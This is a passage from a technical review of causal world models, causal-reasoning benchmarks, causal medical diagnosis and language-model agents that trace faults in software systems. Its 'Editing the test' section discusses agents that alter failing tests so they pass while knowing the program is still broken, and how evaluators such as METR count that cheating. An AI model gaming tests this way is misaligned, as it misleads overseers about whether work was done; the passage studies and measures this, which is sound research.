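These results partly answer the objection that a driver could learn not to push gauge needles without ever drawing a causal graph. The agent need not store anything that looks like a graph, but if its choices are good enough in enough altered circumstances, they contain the same information as one. This condition is hard to meet. A program that repairs one model of printer in ordinary offices does not have to cope with interventions on every variable, and under the theorem it can work with much less causal information.

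The first assumption also excludes the cases that matter most for repair and planning, where the agent acts to change something. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning for decisions that work by changing the environment.

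### From causal models to world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that change their surroundings. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either fix a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, finding an engineer is the better plan, and if engineers are scarce, the robot should attempt the repair. A competent robot's choice therefore shows which plan is more likely to succeed. Someone who sets an agent many such either-or goals and watches its choices can work out the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

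The theorem applies to agents that can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

```
√( 2 × P × (1 − P)  ÷  ( (n − 1) × (1 − δ) ) )
```

For a repair that works 90% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the recovered probability is within 0.14 of the truth if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, within 0.06 for 51 steps and within 0.03 for 201 steps. In the experiments, the error shrank at about the predicted rate as agents learned to reach longer goals.

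Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful can be recovered from agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent must pick the best action, but it can do so without estimating how likely that action is to work. A driver can know that using a pump is the best way to get fuel without knowing how often pumps are out of order.

The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can see completely, so the agent has nothing to diagnose and no reason to use a dipstick. The earlier theorem allowed hidden variables, but not actions that change the outcome. A mechanic deals with both, since the fault is hidden and the repair changes the device. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims, as its title indicates, to extend the later theorem to agents that see only part of their world.

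The recovered model predicts the effects of the agent's own actions, which is the information in Kaelbling's T. Unlike the causal graphs of the earlier sections, it does not by itself specify which variables within a state influence which others.

### Learning to experiment by watching

None of these theorems explains how an agent could acquire its model. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one. This seems to be a problem for language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote rather than by intervening and observing the results.

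Lampinen and colleagues are more hopeful in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They argue that a learner that only watches may still pick up a way of finding out what causes what, and use it later when it can act. For example, an apprentice who has watched an electrician swap bulbs between lamps may run the same kind of test on a pump the electrician never touched, and gain causal knowledge from the result. They report that such learning is possible in a range of settings and works especially well when the training material includes explanations.

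This result is consistent with the self-delusions described above because the experts differ. The deluded learner copied an expert who already knew the fault. If the expert starts out as ignorant as the learner and runs a test to find the fault, the choice of test gives no evidence about what the fault is. P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels out, so conditioning on the action does no harm. Records of people looking for a fault should therefore be safer training material than records of people who already know what it is. Repair manuals and forum threads contain some of both.

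Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding remains a problem for passive learners and that their settings relied on simplifying assumptions. They expect further training with real interaction to produce more robust strategies.

### Asking language models about observing and intervening

Whether language models distinguish observing from intervening can be tested by asking them. The fuel gauge would supply a pair of questions:

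| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Of the cars whose gauges read not-empty, how many have fuel? | 98.7% |
| If someone pushed every needle to not-empty, how many cars would have fuel? | 80% |

A model that reasons only from associations would answer 98.7% to both questions, and one that has only learned to discount correlations might answer 80% to both. A model must therefore answer both correctly to show that it can distinguish them.

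Zhijing Jin and colleagues published the best-known test, CLadder, in 2023, with about 10,000 problems on associations, interventions and counterfactuals. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), even leading models made systematic errors on the last two kinds.

Models have since improved on at least one kind of question. *CausalT5k* (2026) includes 1,360 cases in which an association suggests a false causal claim. The table shows the share of these claims that each model accepted.

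| Model | False causal claims accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 1.5% |

*CausalT5k* attributes the improvement to scale, although the best score belongs to a model much older than GPT-5.2. More seriously, the right answer in all 1,360 cases is "no", so a model that rejected every causal claim would get a perfect score. This counts against the argument in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) that a model must reason about interventions to answer such cases correctly. The figures need to be read alongside results on true claims, because they cover only one half of a pair like the gauge questions.

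According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model may also score highly because it saw the test questions, or very similar ones, during training, or because it picked up a superficial pattern that happens to give the right answers. The paper found that a little extra training on artificial causal problems raised scores dramatically. It cites another study with the same result, but that study did not check whether the models had learned to reason or found a shortcut. One could check this by changing the story and the numbers while keeping the causal structure, and then changing the structure while keeping the story.

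Most of these tests also give the model enough information to work out an answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* objects that they do not measure whether a model can recognize that the evidence is insufficient. In the drug example from the first section, the right recommendation depended on what distinguished the two groups of patients, so a model given only the counts should ask about that first.

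Answering questions about interventions is also a different skill from keeping track of one's own interventions. A language-model agent that repairs software may correctly explain why moving a fuel gauge's needle does not fill the tank, yet guess at the cause of a bug, write the guess in its notes and later mistake it for a finding. To detect this error, a test has to let the agent act and then check what it concludes from its actions. *ACED-Bench* (2026) is a step toward such a test. It measures how language-model agents acquire causal evidence and act on it.

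## Learned systems that diagnose and repair, 2020–2026

A patient can have a disease that has nothing to do with the symptoms they came in with. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) argued that diagnostic programs overlook this because they rank diseases by P(disease | symptoms). A disease can rank highly just because it is common among people like the patient. The paper's example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Many elderly smokers have emphysema, a lung disease, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. A good doctor would suggest something like angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood.

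Richens and colleagues, who worked for the health company Babylon, proposed ranking each disease by the number of symptoms that curing it would remove. They call this number the expected disablement:

```
Expected disablement of D  =  Σ  N(S′) × P(S′ | E, do(D = absent))
```

E is the evidence about the patient, including the symptoms. S′ is a set of symptoms the patient might have after the cure, N(S′) is the number of present symptoms missing from S′, and the sum runs over all possible sets. The probability combines an observation from before the cure with a prediction of the symptoms after it, so it requires the three steps from the first section. Richens and colleagues do all three in one calculation, with a double network much like the one Heckerman and colleagues used for the fuel gauge.

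The two rankings can differ, as in this invented example of 1,000 elderly smokers. Emphysema affects 400 of them and never causes chest pain. Angina affects 100 and causes chest pain in 80. Other conditions cause chest pain in a fifth of the whole group, or 200 people, including 16 of the 80 with pain from angina. So 80 + 200 − 16 = 264 people have chest pain.

| Among the 264 people with chest pain | Emphysema | Angina |
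|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 106 | 84 |
| Probability of the disease | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Would lose their pain after a cure | 0 | 64 |
| Expected disablement | 0 | 0.24 |

Emphysema ranks first by probability, but angina ranks first by expected disablement. Of the 84 people with angina, 4 have pain only from something else, and 16 have a second cause that would sustain the pain if the angina were cured. The emphysema may still need treatment, because expected disablement only ranks diseases as causes of the chest pain.

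### The test against doctors

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on 1,671 written cases, each describing a typical patient with one disease. They compared the program's rankings with the diagnoses of 44 doctors, who each worked through at least 50 cases and listed as many possible diseases as they liked. The program gave a list of the same length, and an answer counted as correct if it included the true disease.

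| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.4% |
| Ranking by probability | 72.5% |
| Ranking by expected disablement | 77.2% |

A related measure, the number of symptoms that would remain after removing every other possible cause, scored 77.3%. All the rankings came from the same network, so the gain of almost five points came from changing how the diseases were ranked. The gain was smaller, 2.5 points, when only the first disease on the list counted. For lists of more than five diseases, the causal ranking missed the true disease about 30% less often. It placed the true disease higher than the probability ranking did in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%.

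The correct answer in each test case was the disease its writer had set out to describe, which by design caused the symptoms. Ranking by cause suits such cases better than ranking by probability, so some of the gain may reflect how the cases were written. The cases also differed from real patients, who often have several conditions at once and no predetermined correct diagnosis.

The calculation also assumes that each disease can produce a symptom on its own, and that the patient's other diseases don't affect whether it does. An earlier version of the paper, *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), says that real diseases probably interact but treats the assumption as a good approximation. It also says that the network in the test was not the one Babylon used for its patients. The published paper originally declared no competing interests. In *Author Correction* (2021), Richens, Lee and Johri stated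 that they were all Babylon employees, and they made their code and test data public.

Since then, much of the research on automated diagnosis has moved from hand-built networks to language models. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, describes their causal abilities as debated, although it credits GPT-4 with inferring the direction of cause and effect between variables in a study of nerve pain. Inferring that direction is not enough to predict how a treatment would affect a particular patient.

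### What a failure-hunting agent gets

Doctors and epidemiologists had to supply the probabilities for Babylon's network. Language-model agents that investigate computer failures usually start without such a network and have to infer the causes from records of what happened.

Large web applications often consist of many small programs, called services, that call one another. When one service fails, the services that depend on it start to fail too, so the alarm may go off a long way from the fault. Engineers call the search for the original fault root cause analysis. An agent doing this work typically has some or all of these records:

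- metrics, which are measurements over time, such as memory use, request counts and error rates
- traces, which show which service called which, how long each call took and whether it succeeded
- logs, which are lines of text that the programs write as they run
- events, such as a program restarting or failing to start

It may also get a list of the system's components and the period when something went wrong. Some agents can run their own database queries or programs on the records.

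Xu and colleagues published OpenRCA, an early public benchmark for such agents, in 2025. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 335 failures and 68 gigabytes of records, and that the best model at first solved about 11%. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), an agent has to find one or two root causes within a half-hour window and give the faulty component, the reason and the time the fault began for each.

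An agent can get all three right by luck. *DataTrace* (2026) points out that OpenRCA grades only the final answer. OpenRCA 2.0 also grades the steps from the fault to the alarm, and found that many correct answers were not grounded in evidence.

Neither version measures whether the agent could have fixed the problem. Benchmarks for coding agents usually test the repair instead, and an agent passes if its changes to the program pass the tests, whether or not it understood the fault. *DataTrace* cites a study, AgentLens, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of passing runs, depending on the model, reached a correct patch through chaotic or unverified steps.

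### Scores in October 2026

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on 90 cases selected from eight public collections, including OpenRCA and ITBench, a 2025 benchmark of tasks in running computer systems. A method scored on a case if the first component it named was a root cause. The table compares two ways of using each model. In the first, the model gets a prepared package of evidence and answers in a single call. In the second, it works through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and writes its own programs to search the records.

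| Model | Single call | Own investigation with Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.9% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 87.0% |

Each case is worth 1.1 points, so the last three models are practically tied in the right-hand column. MiMo failed to finish some cases. Scores also vary between runs, at least for weaker models. Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs with Codex.

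The 11% and 87% scores come from different tasks, so they don't show how much agents have improved on either one. Only 14 of the 90 cases come from the original OpenRCA, and Bi and colleagues asked only for the component, not the reason or the time. They also removed cases with missing or contradictory evidence.

Five published agents with built-in procedures for root cause analysis averaged between 16% and 53% on cheaper models, behind every method that left the investigation to the model. Methods without a language model scored between 6% and 39%. The best of them, NSigma, only looks for the measurement that has risen furthest above its normal level. CIRCA, which uses causal inference, scored 17.8%. RCD, which tries to discover a causal graph from the measurements, scored 5.9%, compared with 5.5% for random guessing.

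So building a method around a causal graph does not guarantee a good diagnosis. A program that has to learn the graph from a short period of noisy measurements may get it wrong. Language models have presumably been trained on a great deal of text about how web services depend on each other, and some of that text contains causal knowledge.

### One fault from alarm to repair

One of the 90 cases comes from a drill on a demonstration web shop. The front page calls the cart service, which calls the inventory service to check the stock.

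```
front page  →  cart  →  inventory address  -- ✗ -->  running copies of inventory
```

Other services reach inventory through an address that forwards calls to its running copies. During the drill, the address stopped matching any of them. Inventory was answering calls at 01:59:22, and one second later the system was refusing the cart's calls. Customers saw errors on the front page, but inventory reported none because no calls were reaching it.

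An agent using GPT-6 Luna and database queries traced the fault as follows:

1. It counted failed calls by service and found that the cart was failing.
2. It searched the logs and found 1,291 lines recording refused connections from the cart to inventory.
3. It checked how many requests inventory was receiving and found that they had dropped from about 1,450 a minute to none.
4. It looked at inventory's own logs and its position in the system, and then named inventory as the root cause.

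Step 2 moves the investigation from the service with the most errors to the service it could not reach. Two of the published agents, also using Luna, stopped one step too early and wrongly identified the cart as the cause. One followed a fixed procedure that never checked the logs. The other traced calls down from the front page and found nothing wrong with inventory, because inventory was no longer receiving calls. NSigma missed the fault because it looks for measurements that go up, and inventory's request count had gone down. It ranked that count second to last among 373 measurements.

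Bi and colleagues describe the diagnosis but not the repair, though the cause makes the repair fairly clear. An engineer would correct the address so that it matches the running copies again. Restarting the cart would not help, because the system would refuse its next call too. Restarting inventory would produce new copies that still receive no calls. Changing the cart to ignore the refusals might stop the alarm, but customers could then order out-of-stock items.

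An agent that correctly named inventory as the faulty component but proposed restarting it would still get full marks on this case. The restart would do nothing, because the fault is in the address, not in the programs behind it.

### Naming the victim

The cart in this drill is what engineers sometimes call a noisy victim, a healthy service that produces errors because something it depends on has failed. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 5,000 investigations of faults in a train-ticket application to find out how often agents blame such services. They had traced by hand how each fault spread through the system, so they could compare an agent's account with what had happened.

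They looked most closely at the failures of two models using the same investigation program. On 500 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 50 times and Qwen3.5-plus failed 104 times. The table shows how often some of the mistakes occurred in those failed runs, and one run can contain several mistakes.

| Mistake | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a noisy victim over a quieter culprit | 42.0% | 32.7% |
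| Misread which side of a call the fault came from | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Kept an early guess despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |

Sonnet therefore blamed a noisy victim in 21 of its 500 runs (about 4%), and Qwen did so in 34 of its 500 (about 7%). This mistake is uncommon overall but accounts for a large share of the remaining failures. Even more of the failures involved misreading the direction of a fault, where the agent found two variables that go together but drew the arrow between them the wrong way.

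Longer causal chains reduced Qwen's accuracy from 85.5% when the fault was two calls away from the alarm to 57.1% when it was five calls away. Sonnet's accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 85.7%. The five-call figures are less reliable because, judging from the percentages, they appear to be based on only 21 cases.

Agents that named the right service often gave a poor account of how the fault had spread. Lu and colleagues scored each agent's reported causal links from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Even among correct answers, no combination of model and program averaged more than 0.67. They report a similar gap for OpenRCA 2.0, where the figures were 76.0% for identifying a correct service and 61.5% for following a verified path. An engineer choosing a repair needs the path too, because it shows which errors should disappear once the fault is gone.

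Agents also misidentify where other agents' failures began. *AgentTrace* (2026) asked GPT-4, by then an old model, to find the step where a group of agents first went wrong. In 47.4% of its 173 wrong answers, GPT-4 chose the step where the agents' error became visible. *AgentTether* (2026) examined failed runs of a banking assistant based on Qwen3.7-max and found that the cause came before the visible symptom in 62 of 78 runs, by a median of four required steps.

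All of these figures depend on somebody knowing the true cause, which is not always easy to identify. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of people independently read long records of failed agent runs and marked the root step. They chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases and agreed on which participant was responsible in 66.1%. An early mistake may cause a second one that somebody could easily have caught, and people can reasonably disagree about which to call the root.

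### Answering before looking

Agents often settle on a cause without gathering the evidence to confirm it. Lu and colleagues counted the checks missing from the same failed runs.

| Check the agent never made | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Test the link between the two services it connected | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Examine the resources or restarts of a named component | 34.0% | 63.5% |
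| Compare the measurements with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Confirm that the proposed cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |

Qwen failed mainly because it did not look in the right places, while Sonnet tended to look there but misread what it found. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* describes a more basic version of Qwen's problem in OpenRCA's own agent, which often left some available files unopened and tended to choose the first anomaly it found.

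The same habit shows up when agents read program code. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) gives them reports of 120 real failures in software that runs across several machines, along with the code from before the repair. The agents often find a relevant component but miss the lines responsible. *DistDebug-Bench* calls one recurring pattern "tunnel vision", in which an agent commits early to a plausible explanation close to the symptom and rarely recovers if the cause is elsewhere.

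Looking longer does not solve the problem by itself. In the study by Lu and colleagues, failed investigations took more rounds of queries than successful ones, by up to 11 rounds on average. Bi and colleagues compared the effect of a better model with the effect of more reasoning time:

| Change | Share of components the agent examined, using Codex | Gain in accuracy, using Codex |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6.1 Sol | From 16% to 12% | 17.8 points |
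| More reasoning effort for GPT-6.1 Sol | From 12% to 17% | 2.2 points |

The better model examined fewer components and found more faults. Extra effort made Sol search more widely but rarely changed its answer. Still, an agent benefits somewhat from choosing its own observations. The same models scored between 4 and 17 points higher in Codex than in a single call with prepared evidence, although Codex also let them analyse the records with their own programs.

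A checklist can get agents to collect more evidence, but in one study it did not help them see which way a fault had travelled. Lu and colleagues built a checklist into several investigation programs. Before the agent starts, it is reminded of the checks that agents often skip. The checklist also summarizes the available data and makes the agent compare its draft answer with the evidence. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of model, program and test collection, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. On one collection, the share of runs with an untested causal link fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, but misreading the direction of a fault did not become less common (it went from 11.8% to 13.6%, a difference that could be chance).

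Agents still make some mistakes when they have little to search for. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on anomalies that other software had already extracted from the records, and identified 16 common types of reasoning failure.

### When a restart is enough

An agent with permission to act can often restart whatever is failing, which takes little effort and requires no diagnosis. A restart often deserves to come first under the rule of comparing a repair's chance of success with the effort it takes, as it did with printers.

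Whether a restart removes the fault depends on where the fault is.

| Fault | What happens to the alarm after a restart | Is the fault gone? |
|---|---|---|
| A program is stuck after a brief network failure | Stops | Yes |
| A program slowly uses up all its memory | Stops, then returns after hours or days | No |
| Inventory's address matches no running copies | Continues | No |
| A disk's records of its own files are damaged | May stop for a while | No |

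Restarting a program is a reasonable first response when users are waiting, the restart is unlikely to do damage, and somebody has saved the logs and measurements. But it hides the fault if everyone assumes that the fault is repaired because the alarm has stopped. A restart can also destroy evidence by clearing the memory before anyone can see what was filling it. If a benchmark checks the alarm for only ten minutes after the repair, restarting a program that runs out of memory once a day will count as a success.

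*Graph of States* (2026) describes an incident on a real production machine that resembles the last row. After several alerts went off, an agent with restricted access to the machine found that the main file system had become read-only, so programs could no longer save anything. The agent then checked the system's logs, which recorded damage to the data that tracks where files are. An agent that stopped at the first finding might have made the file system writable again. That could have silenced the alerts for a time, but writing to a damaged file system can make the damage worse. A sounder repair would be to stop the programs, copy what can be saved and repair the file system before anyone writes to it. *Graph of States* ends its account with the diagnosis.

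### Editing the test

A coding agent that has to make a failing test pass can repair the program or edit the test. The test result is evidence about the program, much as a gauge's needle is evidence about the level in a tank, so editing the test looks like the same mistake as pushing the needle to fill the tank. But the agent may edit the test for some reason other than confusing evidence with cause.

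A confused agent edits a test and believes that the program works because the test now passes. Another agent may know that the program is still broken but edit the test anyway because its goal is a passing test. This second agent makes no causal mistake, and it resembles the softbot that could satisfy a request to find paper.tex by renaming another file.

The two agents need different remedies. Teaching an agent what tests measure will not stop it from editing them if it already knows. Such an agent needs a goal that refers to the program's behavior, or tests that it cannot change. One way to tell the two agents apart is to ask whether an untouched copy of the test would pass. The confused agent should expect it to pass, and the other should expect it to fail. An agent may not answer honestly, so its behavior is also worth checking. If it edits the test only when nobody is going to run the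 original, it probably understands what the edit does.

(Sometimes the test is wrong and the program is right. Editing the test is then the correct repair.)

How evaluators count such edits can change their view of what an agent can do. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR wrote in June 2026 about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose measured horizon depends on how METR scores this kind of cheating. As an invented example, suppose that in 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly 30 times, cheats 40 times and fails 30 times. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 30% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluators discard those attempts. Its horizon is therefore above, below or exactly eight hours, respectively.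 Evaluators can't tell from any of these rates whether the model was confused or knew what it was doing.

### What staged faults can show

People deliberately caused most of the failures in these benchmarks. *Beyond Microservices* calls OpenRCA's failures real, but Bi and colleagues say the faults in all their sources came from fault-injection tools, competition organizers or drills. Staged faults are very useful for research because somebody intervened on the system, so the experimenters know the cause without having to infer it. They can then count how often an agent names a victim of the fault instead of its cause, and can give competing agents the same fault.

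The cases are also tidier than ordinary failures. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and rejected 194 (36%). In 69 of the rejected cases, the period before the fault was already abnormal, and in 56 neither a language model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the records. They also excluded cases with several faults at once. These exclusions make the scores fairer, since nobody could solve a case that left no evidence. But an engineer on duty cannot exclude such cases, so accuracy in deployment could be well below 87%.

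The three demonstration applications that Lu and colleagues used are open source, so the models' training data may have included material about them. This matters less when comparing two programs that use the same model than when predicting how well an agent will perform on a company's private system.

Recorded failures also leave out the effects of an agent's actions. An engineer can send a test request, switch off a suspect component or undo a recent update, and learn from the result. An agent working from a recording can only choose which parts to read, so it can't confirm a cause by removing it or do any harm by removing the wrong component.

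An agent's actions can also create misleading evidence. Suppose an agent investigating the web shop tests inventory by hand but uses the wrong port number. The system refuses the connection, just as it refused the cart's. If the agent forgets that it chose the port itself, it may record the refusal as another symptom. This mistake is related to the self-delusions of sequence models. It cannot happen when the agent works from a recording, because the agent's actions add nothing to the evidence. To catch it, experimenters would have to let the agent work on a running copy of the system and keep watching for some time after the alarm stopped.
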